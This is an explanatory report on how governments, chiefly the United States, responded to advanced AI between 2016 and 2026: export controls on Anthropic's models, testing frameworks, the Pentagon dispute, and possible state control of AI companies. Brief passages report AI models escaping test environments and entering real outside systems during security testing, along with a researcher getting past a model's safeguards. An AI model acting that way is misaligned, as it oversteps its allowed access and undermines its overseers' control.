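In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Two days after the last game, South Korea announced about 1 trillion won ($860 million) in AI funding over five years. Officials had reportedly already been working on such a plan, so the match may only have brought the announcement forward.

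In July 2017 China's State Council told ministries and provinces to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China would probably have had an ambitious plan even without AlphaGo, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called China's Sputnik moment, a phrase many writers have repeated. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had begun a large study of AI strategy in late 2015, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Several ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and American government reports on AI that October gave Chinese planners another reason to hurry. When AlphaGo beat the top Chinese player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, the authorities stopped live broadcasts of the games in China, which would be odd if they wanted to use the match to rally support. The matches may still have won AI's supporters the attention of senior leaders, much as Sputnik helped the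 supporters of school aid.

After the release of ChatGPT, Italy's privacy regulator blocked the chatbot for a month, but China was the first large country to write binding rules for such systems. Its internet regulator published a draft 132 days after the release and the final version after 222 days. The regulator could reuse much of its recent work on rules for recommendation algorithms and for faked images and video. The final version was milder than the draft and required officials to encourage the technology as well as police it.

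The American response started in May 2023, when the White House hosted a meeting with the heads of four AI companies. Seven companies made voluntary promises in July, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on 30 October. It mostly gave federal agencies tasks and deadlines. It also used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no known model had then reached. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

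Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, 28 countries and the European Union, including both China and the United States, issued a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. It warned of possibly catastrophic harm but was not binding. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test frontier models. Trump's government kept the American one, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so the United States already had a testing body when the next alarm came.

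DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download, nearly matched the best American models of its time. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called the model a wake-up call. Several governments then barred DeepSeek from official devices, mainly to protect data.

Trump's early measures to speed up American AI were not a reaction to DeepSeek, since they all came before the market fell. He revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released R1. The next day he announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, and on 23 January he told agencies to remove barriers to AI. In April his administration did restrict sales of a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, but it relented within months.

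### Mythos and the banks

The main alarm of 2026 came on 7 April, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave it to a few large technology and finance companies so they could protect important systems before similar models became available. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), Anthropic had already discussed the model's abilities with American officials.

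In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. Governments took no notable action, and OpenAI released the whole model that November. The fear was that people might someday flood the internet with fake text. When Anthropic held back a model in 2026, it could point to specific flaws the model had found in software that banks and governments used every day.

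Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of some of the country's largest banks to the Treasury on the day of the announcement to warn them about Mythos and similar models. The Hill's *Bessent summons bank executives over Anthropic cyber risk* (2026) places the meeting on that Tuesday, and a law firm's note on a Columbia Law School blog gives the date as 7 April. The meeting could happen so quickly partly because many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed this on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

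The banks received a warning but no new obligations. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which relies on unnamed insiders, describes days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials. On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. An adviser to Trump told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Wiles wanted to hear Amodei out and start planning how to proceed.

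The Commerce Department took the first formal step on 5 May, when it announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so the danger was no longer confined to a model that one company kept restricted. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that CAISI's staff had to take down the announcement's web page within days and received no explanation.

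| Date in 2026 | American act | Days after 7 April | Who had to obey | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Warning to bank chiefs | 0 | Nobody | Neither |
| 5 May | Testing agreements | 28 | Nobody outside the agreements | Light restraint |
| 2 June | Executive order | 56 | Federal agencies | Both |
| 8 June (date of report) | National security memo | 62 | National security agencies | Mostly acceleration |
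| 12 June | Export-control letter | 66 | Anthropic | Restraint |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | 84 | Anthropic, under new commitments | Restraint eased |
| 3 August | Testing framework finalized | 118 | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Light restraint |
| 24 September (date of report) | Request to withhold models from British testers | 170 | Nobody | Restraint on foreign access |

### An order cancelled and then signed

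Officials agreed that Mythos mattered but disagreed about what to do. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism* describes three camps in the White House. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wanted few rules so that American companies could stay ahead of China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's camp wanted higher barriers around models like Mythos because it feared China would get hold of them. Bessent and Wiles wanted companies to voluntarily show the government new models before release.

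China could thus be cited in support of both looser and tighter control. Sacks told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the United States should strengthen its own systems now. If he was right, restricting American models would gain little time, but even six months could be very useful to a bank that still had software to repair.

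Hassett suggested that future models might go through approval "just like an FDA drug", but other officials quickly disowned the idea and he soon backed away from it. Agencies also competed over the work. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent was privately alarmed at the slow pace and thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was not moving fast enough. Cairncross complained that the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

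By 20 May the White House had an order ready and had invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. It cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already in the air. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks had telephoned Trump that morning and warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system in practice. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also took part in the lobbying. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

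Days earlier, Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and more than 60 allies had pressed the president in the other direction, asking him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. The cancelled order was much weaker. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that most of it directed the government to protect its own computers, and they warn that blocking modest rules would make panicked and indiscriminate ones more likely later.

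Twelve days after the cancellation, on 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical order. The clearest change was in the review. The May draft let companies give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before they shared it with other trusted partners, and the final text cut this to 30. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process in three steps:

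1. The National Security Agency and others develop a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

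Agencies had 60 days to design this framework and 30 days for most of the work on defending government networks. The order bound the agencies but not the companies, and it stated that it did not authorize any mandatory licence or approval for a new model.

Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw the order as a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off approach. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the order keeps a permissive environment for developers. The text supports the law firm's interpretation better, because a company could ignore the framework without breaking any rule in it. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute worried that officials would use a supposedly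 voluntary scheme to gain control over AI development.

Within a week, the president issued a memo that instead favoured speed. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that it called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. The Pentagon had already been under orders since January to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. The government therefore wanted up to 30 days to examine a model before its makers shared it, and wanted the military to have it within 30 days of release. The two goals are compatible, but both rest on the belief that the models are powerful, and neither requires companies to build them more slowly.

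### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing under its framework, Anthropic received a letter from his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence for foreign access to two newly released models, Fable 5 for general use and the more restricted Mythos 5. The requirement covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company described this as the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

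The letter followed a report from Amazon that a researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a frenzied process after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding on. Before Congress in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, would not confirm Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026), adding that the department had assessed the risk itself.

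The seriousness of the finding is disputed. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that no developer could make safeguards that nobody would ever get around, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. The letter gave no details of the finding. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), its stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. That reason could be sound even if the finding was trivial, but it would apply to any company with a comparable model.

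The letter was possible because export-control law lets the department tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The department did not have to publish a rule or hold a hearing, and Kessler said that it did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. It had often used such letters for sales of chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains what was new in this one:

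- It treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, where earlier rules had covered only its weights or code.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department's own opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 pointed the other way for cloud software. A bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress.
- It covered every foreigner in the world, on the basis of a rule about military intelligence in particular countries.

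A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the export-control letter struck down. In Congress, a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the action a significant new use of export controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, 18 days after the export-control letter, he lifted the controls on both models, before the lawsuit or the criticism could affect them.

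According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to look actively for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company did not keep these promises. Italy's order against ChatGPT had worked in much the same way, because a quick block gave the regulator, the Garante, bargaining power. However, the Garante published its conditions, while Lutnick dealt with Anthropic by private letter.

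The letter also made the framework less voluntary for other companies. The framework disclaimed any power to compel them, but it had now acquired some through a different law. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

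### Incidents during testing

Until the summer, the government had worried mainly about what criminals or foreign states might do with a model. An incident in July involved OpenAI systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Other developers reported incidents during their own security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models entered real outside systems, and Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also done this.

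On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary testing framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official would not say what was in it, and the White House arranged to discuss it with companies the next day. The June order had set a deadline of Saturday 1 August, and the framework arrived on the next working day, so its timing need not have been a response to the July incident. It may also have been poorly suited to that kind of incident, because the order provides for a review when a developer is preparing to share a model with partners, and an accident during the developer's own testing can happen earlier.

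Two days later Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the administration and companies were working on secret safety measures and that lawmakers were attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy. The framework was still unpublished in September. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a published test of hacking ability would help people who wanted to build or hide that ability. That reason applies less clearly to the deadlines, the companies taking part or the consequences of a bad result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has ever asked a company to hold back a model under the framework, or what happened if the company refused.

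Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, reported on 2 September that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI but was meanwhile struggling with divisions at home. Two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails (reprinted in Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, 2026). According to a summary of the Journal's account by the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews, advisers were split into two camps, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped hold off regulation, and Trump said none was needed.

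Trump publicly called concerns about AI safety a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which draws on the *New York Times*. In June his own CIA director, John Ratcliffe, had compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The Copenhagen School studies this kind of speech, and Ratcliffe had plenty of authority, but his most important audience, the president, was not persuaded, or at least not for long. Part of the American government was treating AI as an emergency while the president denied that there was one. That would help explain why so much of the response took the form of meetings, requests and private letters, which officials could arrange without asking Trump to announce a change of policy.

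On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until after an American review. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the purpose was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Britain's institute, created in the Bletchley period, had helped test Fable's safeguards months earlier. If the companies complied, the request would delay a check by experienced outside testers to protect an American head start.

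In November the independence of the American testers also came into question. CAISI had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. A shorter chain of command could speed up decisions in a crisis, but it could also let political staff see, and perhaps influence, a worrying test result before anyone else hears of it.

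### Other governments

The European Union had the strongest powers ready in 2026, but they had taken years to prepare. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026, 1,341 days after ChatGPT's release. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

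These powers happened to arrive just as companies were disclosing that their AI agents had got out of test environments. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. An investigation is slower than Lutnick's letter and may fail, since some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. But the companies would know which law they had allegedly broken and could answer the charge.

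China had rules for generative AI in place well before Mythos, and it has since required labels on AI-generated content. A revised national emergency plan in early 2025 lists AI risks among the dangers officials should prepare for. In August 2025 the State Council called for the extensive use of AI in six key sectors and set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI-enabled devices and AI agents by 2027. China therefore restricts what companies offer the public while strongly promoting the technology's spread, and it began doing both before any single alarm required it.

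International responses in 2026 came quickly but imposed few obligations. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The promise to share alerts resembles the notification treaty that followed Chernobyl, but is not legally binding. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year could be enough for an agreement with few obligations,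 since the Chernobyl conventions took five months, but the Montreal Protocol, which restricted an industry, took more than two years.

American states have passed the binding rules that the federal government avoided. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report them and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028.

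Mythos could not have caused most of this. California adopted its law in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a broader bill, and New York's legislature had also passed its bill before Mythos. The federal government was resisting general rules, with White House officials pressing Congress to override state AI laws, in the same months that it was improvising a much harsher measure against one company.

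### Which measures were fast

The speed of the American response depended largely on how many people had to agree. Two officials could call a meeting on the day of the announcement, and one cabinet secretary could sign a letter that took a product away from its users within hours. An executive order that placed no requirements on companies took 56 days, because rival advisers and company heads all had access to the president. General rules binding on companies took years in the European Union and at least several months in US state legislatures.

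The letter to Anthropic is the main exception to the idea that governments can act quickly only when the action is harmless. It was fast and binding and imposed real costs, but it applied to only one company and its legal basis was doubtful. In those respects it resembles Germany's unlawful shutdown orders after Fukushima, which the companies also obeyed at once. Lutnick withdrew his controls after 18 days, so courts had very little time to rule on them while they were in force.

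The direction of these reactions is harder to classify than their speed. By a simple count, 2026 brought more restraint than the years before it, and from an administration that had promised the opposite. But nearly all of that restraint concerned who could use a finished model and when. None of the measures described here, in any country, limited how capable a model a company could train. The chip restrictions of 2025 and the letter of June 2026 both aimed to keep technology from rivals, which a government trying to win a race would also do. The request about British testers applied the same approach to an ally.

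Differences between the alarms may partly explain this. Mythos was frightening because of what an attacker could do with it, and the obvious remedy is to control access and repair software. The incidents during testing happened while companies were using their own models, so tighter control over customers would not have prevented them. By early December the European Commission had not opened an investigation into those incidents, though the prospect of one was the clearest official response to them.

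## How a government could take control of AI companies

In June 2026, a single letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick caused Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, although the government owned no part of the company. A state can exert considerable control over companies without nationalizing them. *Soft nationalization* is growing state control over private companies through contracts, rules, security demands or shareholdings, without full ownership.

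The table lists seven steps the American government could take, roughly from lightest to heaviest. The times are rough estimates based on earlier cases.

| Step | Power it needs | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Defense Production Act, through an executive order | Months | The next president can revoke them |
| Security rules | Contract terms or export controls, or a new law to bind every company | Days for one company, years to build secure sites | Foreign parts and foreign staff |
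| Priority contracts | Defense Production Act | Days | Disputes over terms |
| Shareholdings | The company's consent, and money | Weeks | Companies that can raise money elsewhere |
| Directed production | Little-tested parts of the Defense Production Act | Days to order, then a lawsuit | Courts, and staff who refuse |
| Merged state project | Money and probably a law from Congress | Months to start, years to build | Company resistance, loss of researchers |
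| Full ownership | An act of Congress, and compensation | Months at the very least | Cost |

A government can skip steps, and a more intrusive step doesn't always give it more control. Officials with a small shareholding in a company may have less say over its model than officials who can refuse the model an export licence.

### Reporting, security and priority orders

President Biden's 2023 executive order is the precedent for requiring AI companies to report to the government. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require the reports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that Biden relied on the part of the Defense Production Act that lets the government gather information, a far milder power than making a company produce something. Republicans still called the order overreach, and Trump later revoked it.

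Reporting matters because officials may know little about what the companies have built. Harris and Harris (2025) suggest in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the American government does, because China is free to spy on American companies. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, from AI researchers to former special forces operators.

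Security rules are the natural response, but carrying them out takes much longer than writing them. American data centres depend on Chinese components, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Harris and Harris argue that builders can't add proper security to a finished data centre, so a government that waits for an emergency will have to use insecure buildings or build new ones. Many researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, so strict vetting could remove some of the people the government most needs.

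Priority orders are easier. Rozenshtein compares them to jumping a queue, because the government gets the same model as everyone else but gets it first. Agencies already use this power regularly, including for software. It would matter most when computing power is scarce, because a large enough order would leave commercial customers waiting. The Defense Production Act was due to lapse in September 2026, but the administration was still turning to it in late October to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

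### Buying a share

The American government acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel quickly. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met him four days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. All of the money came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid, and Congress didn't have to vote on the deal.

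The US government's stake in Intel gave it little formal control, since the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Trump had far more influence over Intel in the two weeks before the deal, when he was threatening its chief executive, than the shares gave him afterwards.

Governments have taken much larger stakes when a company was about to fail. In September 2008, the insurer AIG needed an $85 billion loan to survive, and within about a day the Federal Reserve secured a claim to nearly 80% of the company. The leading AI companies have been able to raise money from investors, so they can refuse such terms. A collapse in AI investment could put some of them in AIG's position, even if no one considered AI itself an emergency.

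In 2026 politicians on both the left and the right proposed public stakes in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of each large AI company. On 5 June Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was not taking part.

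According to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake in July. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI labs, but when *Time* asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He added that the government had made about $60 billion from its stake in Intel.

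These proposals differ greatly in how much control they would bring. A government that owned 5% of a company would receive part of the profits but could be outvoted on everything, while one that owned half could block any decision that needs a majority. The proposals also have little to do with emergencies. Lichtenberg traces Trump's remarks to anger among Trump's own supporters about lost jobs and the power of a few technologists, and the proposed remedy was mostly to share the money.

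### Forcing a company to build something

Besides issuing priority orders, the president can use the Defense Production Act to allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. Rozenshtein notes that presidents have barely used this allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminum, so courts have had little chance to rule on its limits.

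The answer probably depends on whether the government is demanding an existing product or a new one. Suppose an AI company sells the Pentagon a model on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance. If the government demands the same model without that condition, it can argue that the product hasn't changed and that the act lets it set the terms. The company can reply that the condition is part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

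Forcing the company to retrain the model is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, which a company can generally refuse to supply. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague laws. In 2016 a judge refused to order Apple to help the government unlock an iPhone, though that case involved a weaker law. A company might also argue that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment because training a model is a form of speech, a question no court has settled.

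A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest, since refusal is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order. A court can do this within days. But the government may never need to issue an order. Rozenshtein argues that the threat of one can be enough to change a company's behaviour, and that legal uncertainty makes the threat more useful.

Threats can also do political damage. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support. Congress must periodically renew the act, so a president who loses that support could lose the power.

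### Taking over an industry

The United States took over its railroads during the First World War. After it entered the war in April 1917, the rail companies tried to coordinate their traffic voluntarily, but loaded freight cars soon jammed the eastern ports. Government agencies made this worse by marking so much freight as urgent that the label meant little. President Woodrow Wilson announced on 26 December that the government would take control, and it did so two days later. He could act that quickly because a law passed in August 1916 already allowed the president to take over transport in wartime.

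The railroads' owners kept them under Wilson, so he didn't nationalize them in the strict sense. Congress agreed the following March to pay the companies a yearly rent based on their recent earnings. The government ran the lines as a single system, lost more than $1 billion, and returned them to their owners on 1 March 1920. Rail unions had wanted permanent public ownership, but Congress rejected it.

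Nuclear technology is the main American example of a true state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly every plant that could make it. The act made information about producing or using that material secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even if that person had never seen a government file. It also cut off most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

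Congress could create this monopoly fairly easily because it was deciding how to run a government project in peacetime. The government had already paid for the factories, so there was no large private industry to buy out. Even then, companies such as General Electric ran many of the plants under contract.

The US government loosened its monopoly on nuclear technology after eight years. By 1954 politicians hoped for cheap nuclear electricity and worried that Britain and the Soviet Union would provide it first. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own and run reactors under a licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The Act also allowed more sharing of civilian technology with friendly countries, but the government never gave up its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

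A government monopoly on AI would start from the opposite position, because private companies own the models and most of the data centres and chips. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, and $1 trillion is about a seventh of what the federal government spends in a year. The government could instead buy just a company's AI laboratory, but separating it from the rest of the company would be difficult because the big firms have built their other products around the models.

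A government might be able to create a merged state project without buying the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the US president could use the Defense Production Act to direct computing power to a government project, leaving too little for anyone else to train a frontier model. The companies would still exist and could sell their older models. Lawyers disagree about whether the president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts. In 1952, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which Congress had not authorized.

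### The Anthropic dispute

The American government's most forceful attempt to control an AI company began with a contract dispute. The Pentagon had agreed not to use Anthropic's model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted his terms by the 27th.

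After Anthropic refused, the government did almost the opposite of what Hegseth had threatened. Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier it suspects of exposing it to spying or sabotage. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the label was hard to reconcile with the claim that the military could not do without Claude.

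The announcements were also broader than the formal orders. Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but also that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* noted that the government had not yet issued a formal exclusion order under the supply chain law, or any government-wide instructions. The Pentagon still took serious steps. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that it formally notified the company on 4 March, cancelled its contracts, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

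*Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) predicted that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk would not hold up in court, which proved half right. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found unlawful retaliation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim".

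On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

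The government went from threatening the company to punishing it in three days, while the appeals court ruled 210 days after the announcement. In April, the court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, and found the harm to the company "relatively contained". Courts would probably reason the same way if a company resisted control in a real emergency.

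### Nvidia and its chief executive

In November 2026, a dispute arose over who should run the chipmaker Nvidia. Its head, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after a scandal about his private life, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The *Washington Post* then reported that Pete Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act to put pressure on the board. A Pentagon official said these discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

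The act doesn't let a president choose a company's managers. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, an administration official told the *Post* that the act could be used to force Nvidia to move production to less profitable military work. If the report is true, officials considered using the act's power over production to win a dispute about Nvidia's management.

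The informal pressure is less in doubt, because Trump described it himself. He said he had been in touch with the board and "convinced them" to bring Huang back. Vice President JD Vance reportedly helped reassure the directors that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat. Senators from both parties asked which officials had told the board this, and on what basis.

| Case | What officials said or reportedly discussed | What the government did |
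|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February–March | Forcing it to supply Claude, banning all business between it and military contractors | Cancelled contracts and excluded it from Pentagon work |
| Stakes in AI companies, June–October | Taking shares, possibly through a public fund | Held talks, by some accounts |
| Nvidia, November | Using the Defense Production Act against the board, which the Pentagon denies | Lobbied and reassured the board |

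No government took ownership of a company in any of these cases. Officials wanted Anthropic to supply its product on their terms and Nvidia to keep a particular chief executive, and they could pursue both aims without owning either company.

### Whether a takeover is likely

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the American government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to realize that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. As Harris and Harris summarize his argument, warning shots such as a shocking demonstration or an attack would alert the security agencies, and proposals that had seemed outrageous would suddenly reach the president. He thought the companies might work for the government much as defence contractors do, and did not insist on literal nationalization.

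Other analysts think the government is more likely to build up control gradually. In their view, it cares mainly about a few things, such as cyberattacks, weapons and keeping technology from China, and it can control those while leaving the rest of the business alone. American politicians also tend to believe that private competition is why the country leads in AI, so they would try lighter measures for several years and turn to full ownership only if those failed.

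Critics of this forecast object that it treats AI too much like an ordinary technology. They argue that if a president became convinced that superintelligence would decide the country's future, government lawyers would probably find a way around the financial and legal obstacles. The result might be almost the same as nationalization. Both forecasts could be right, but for different levels of government alarm.

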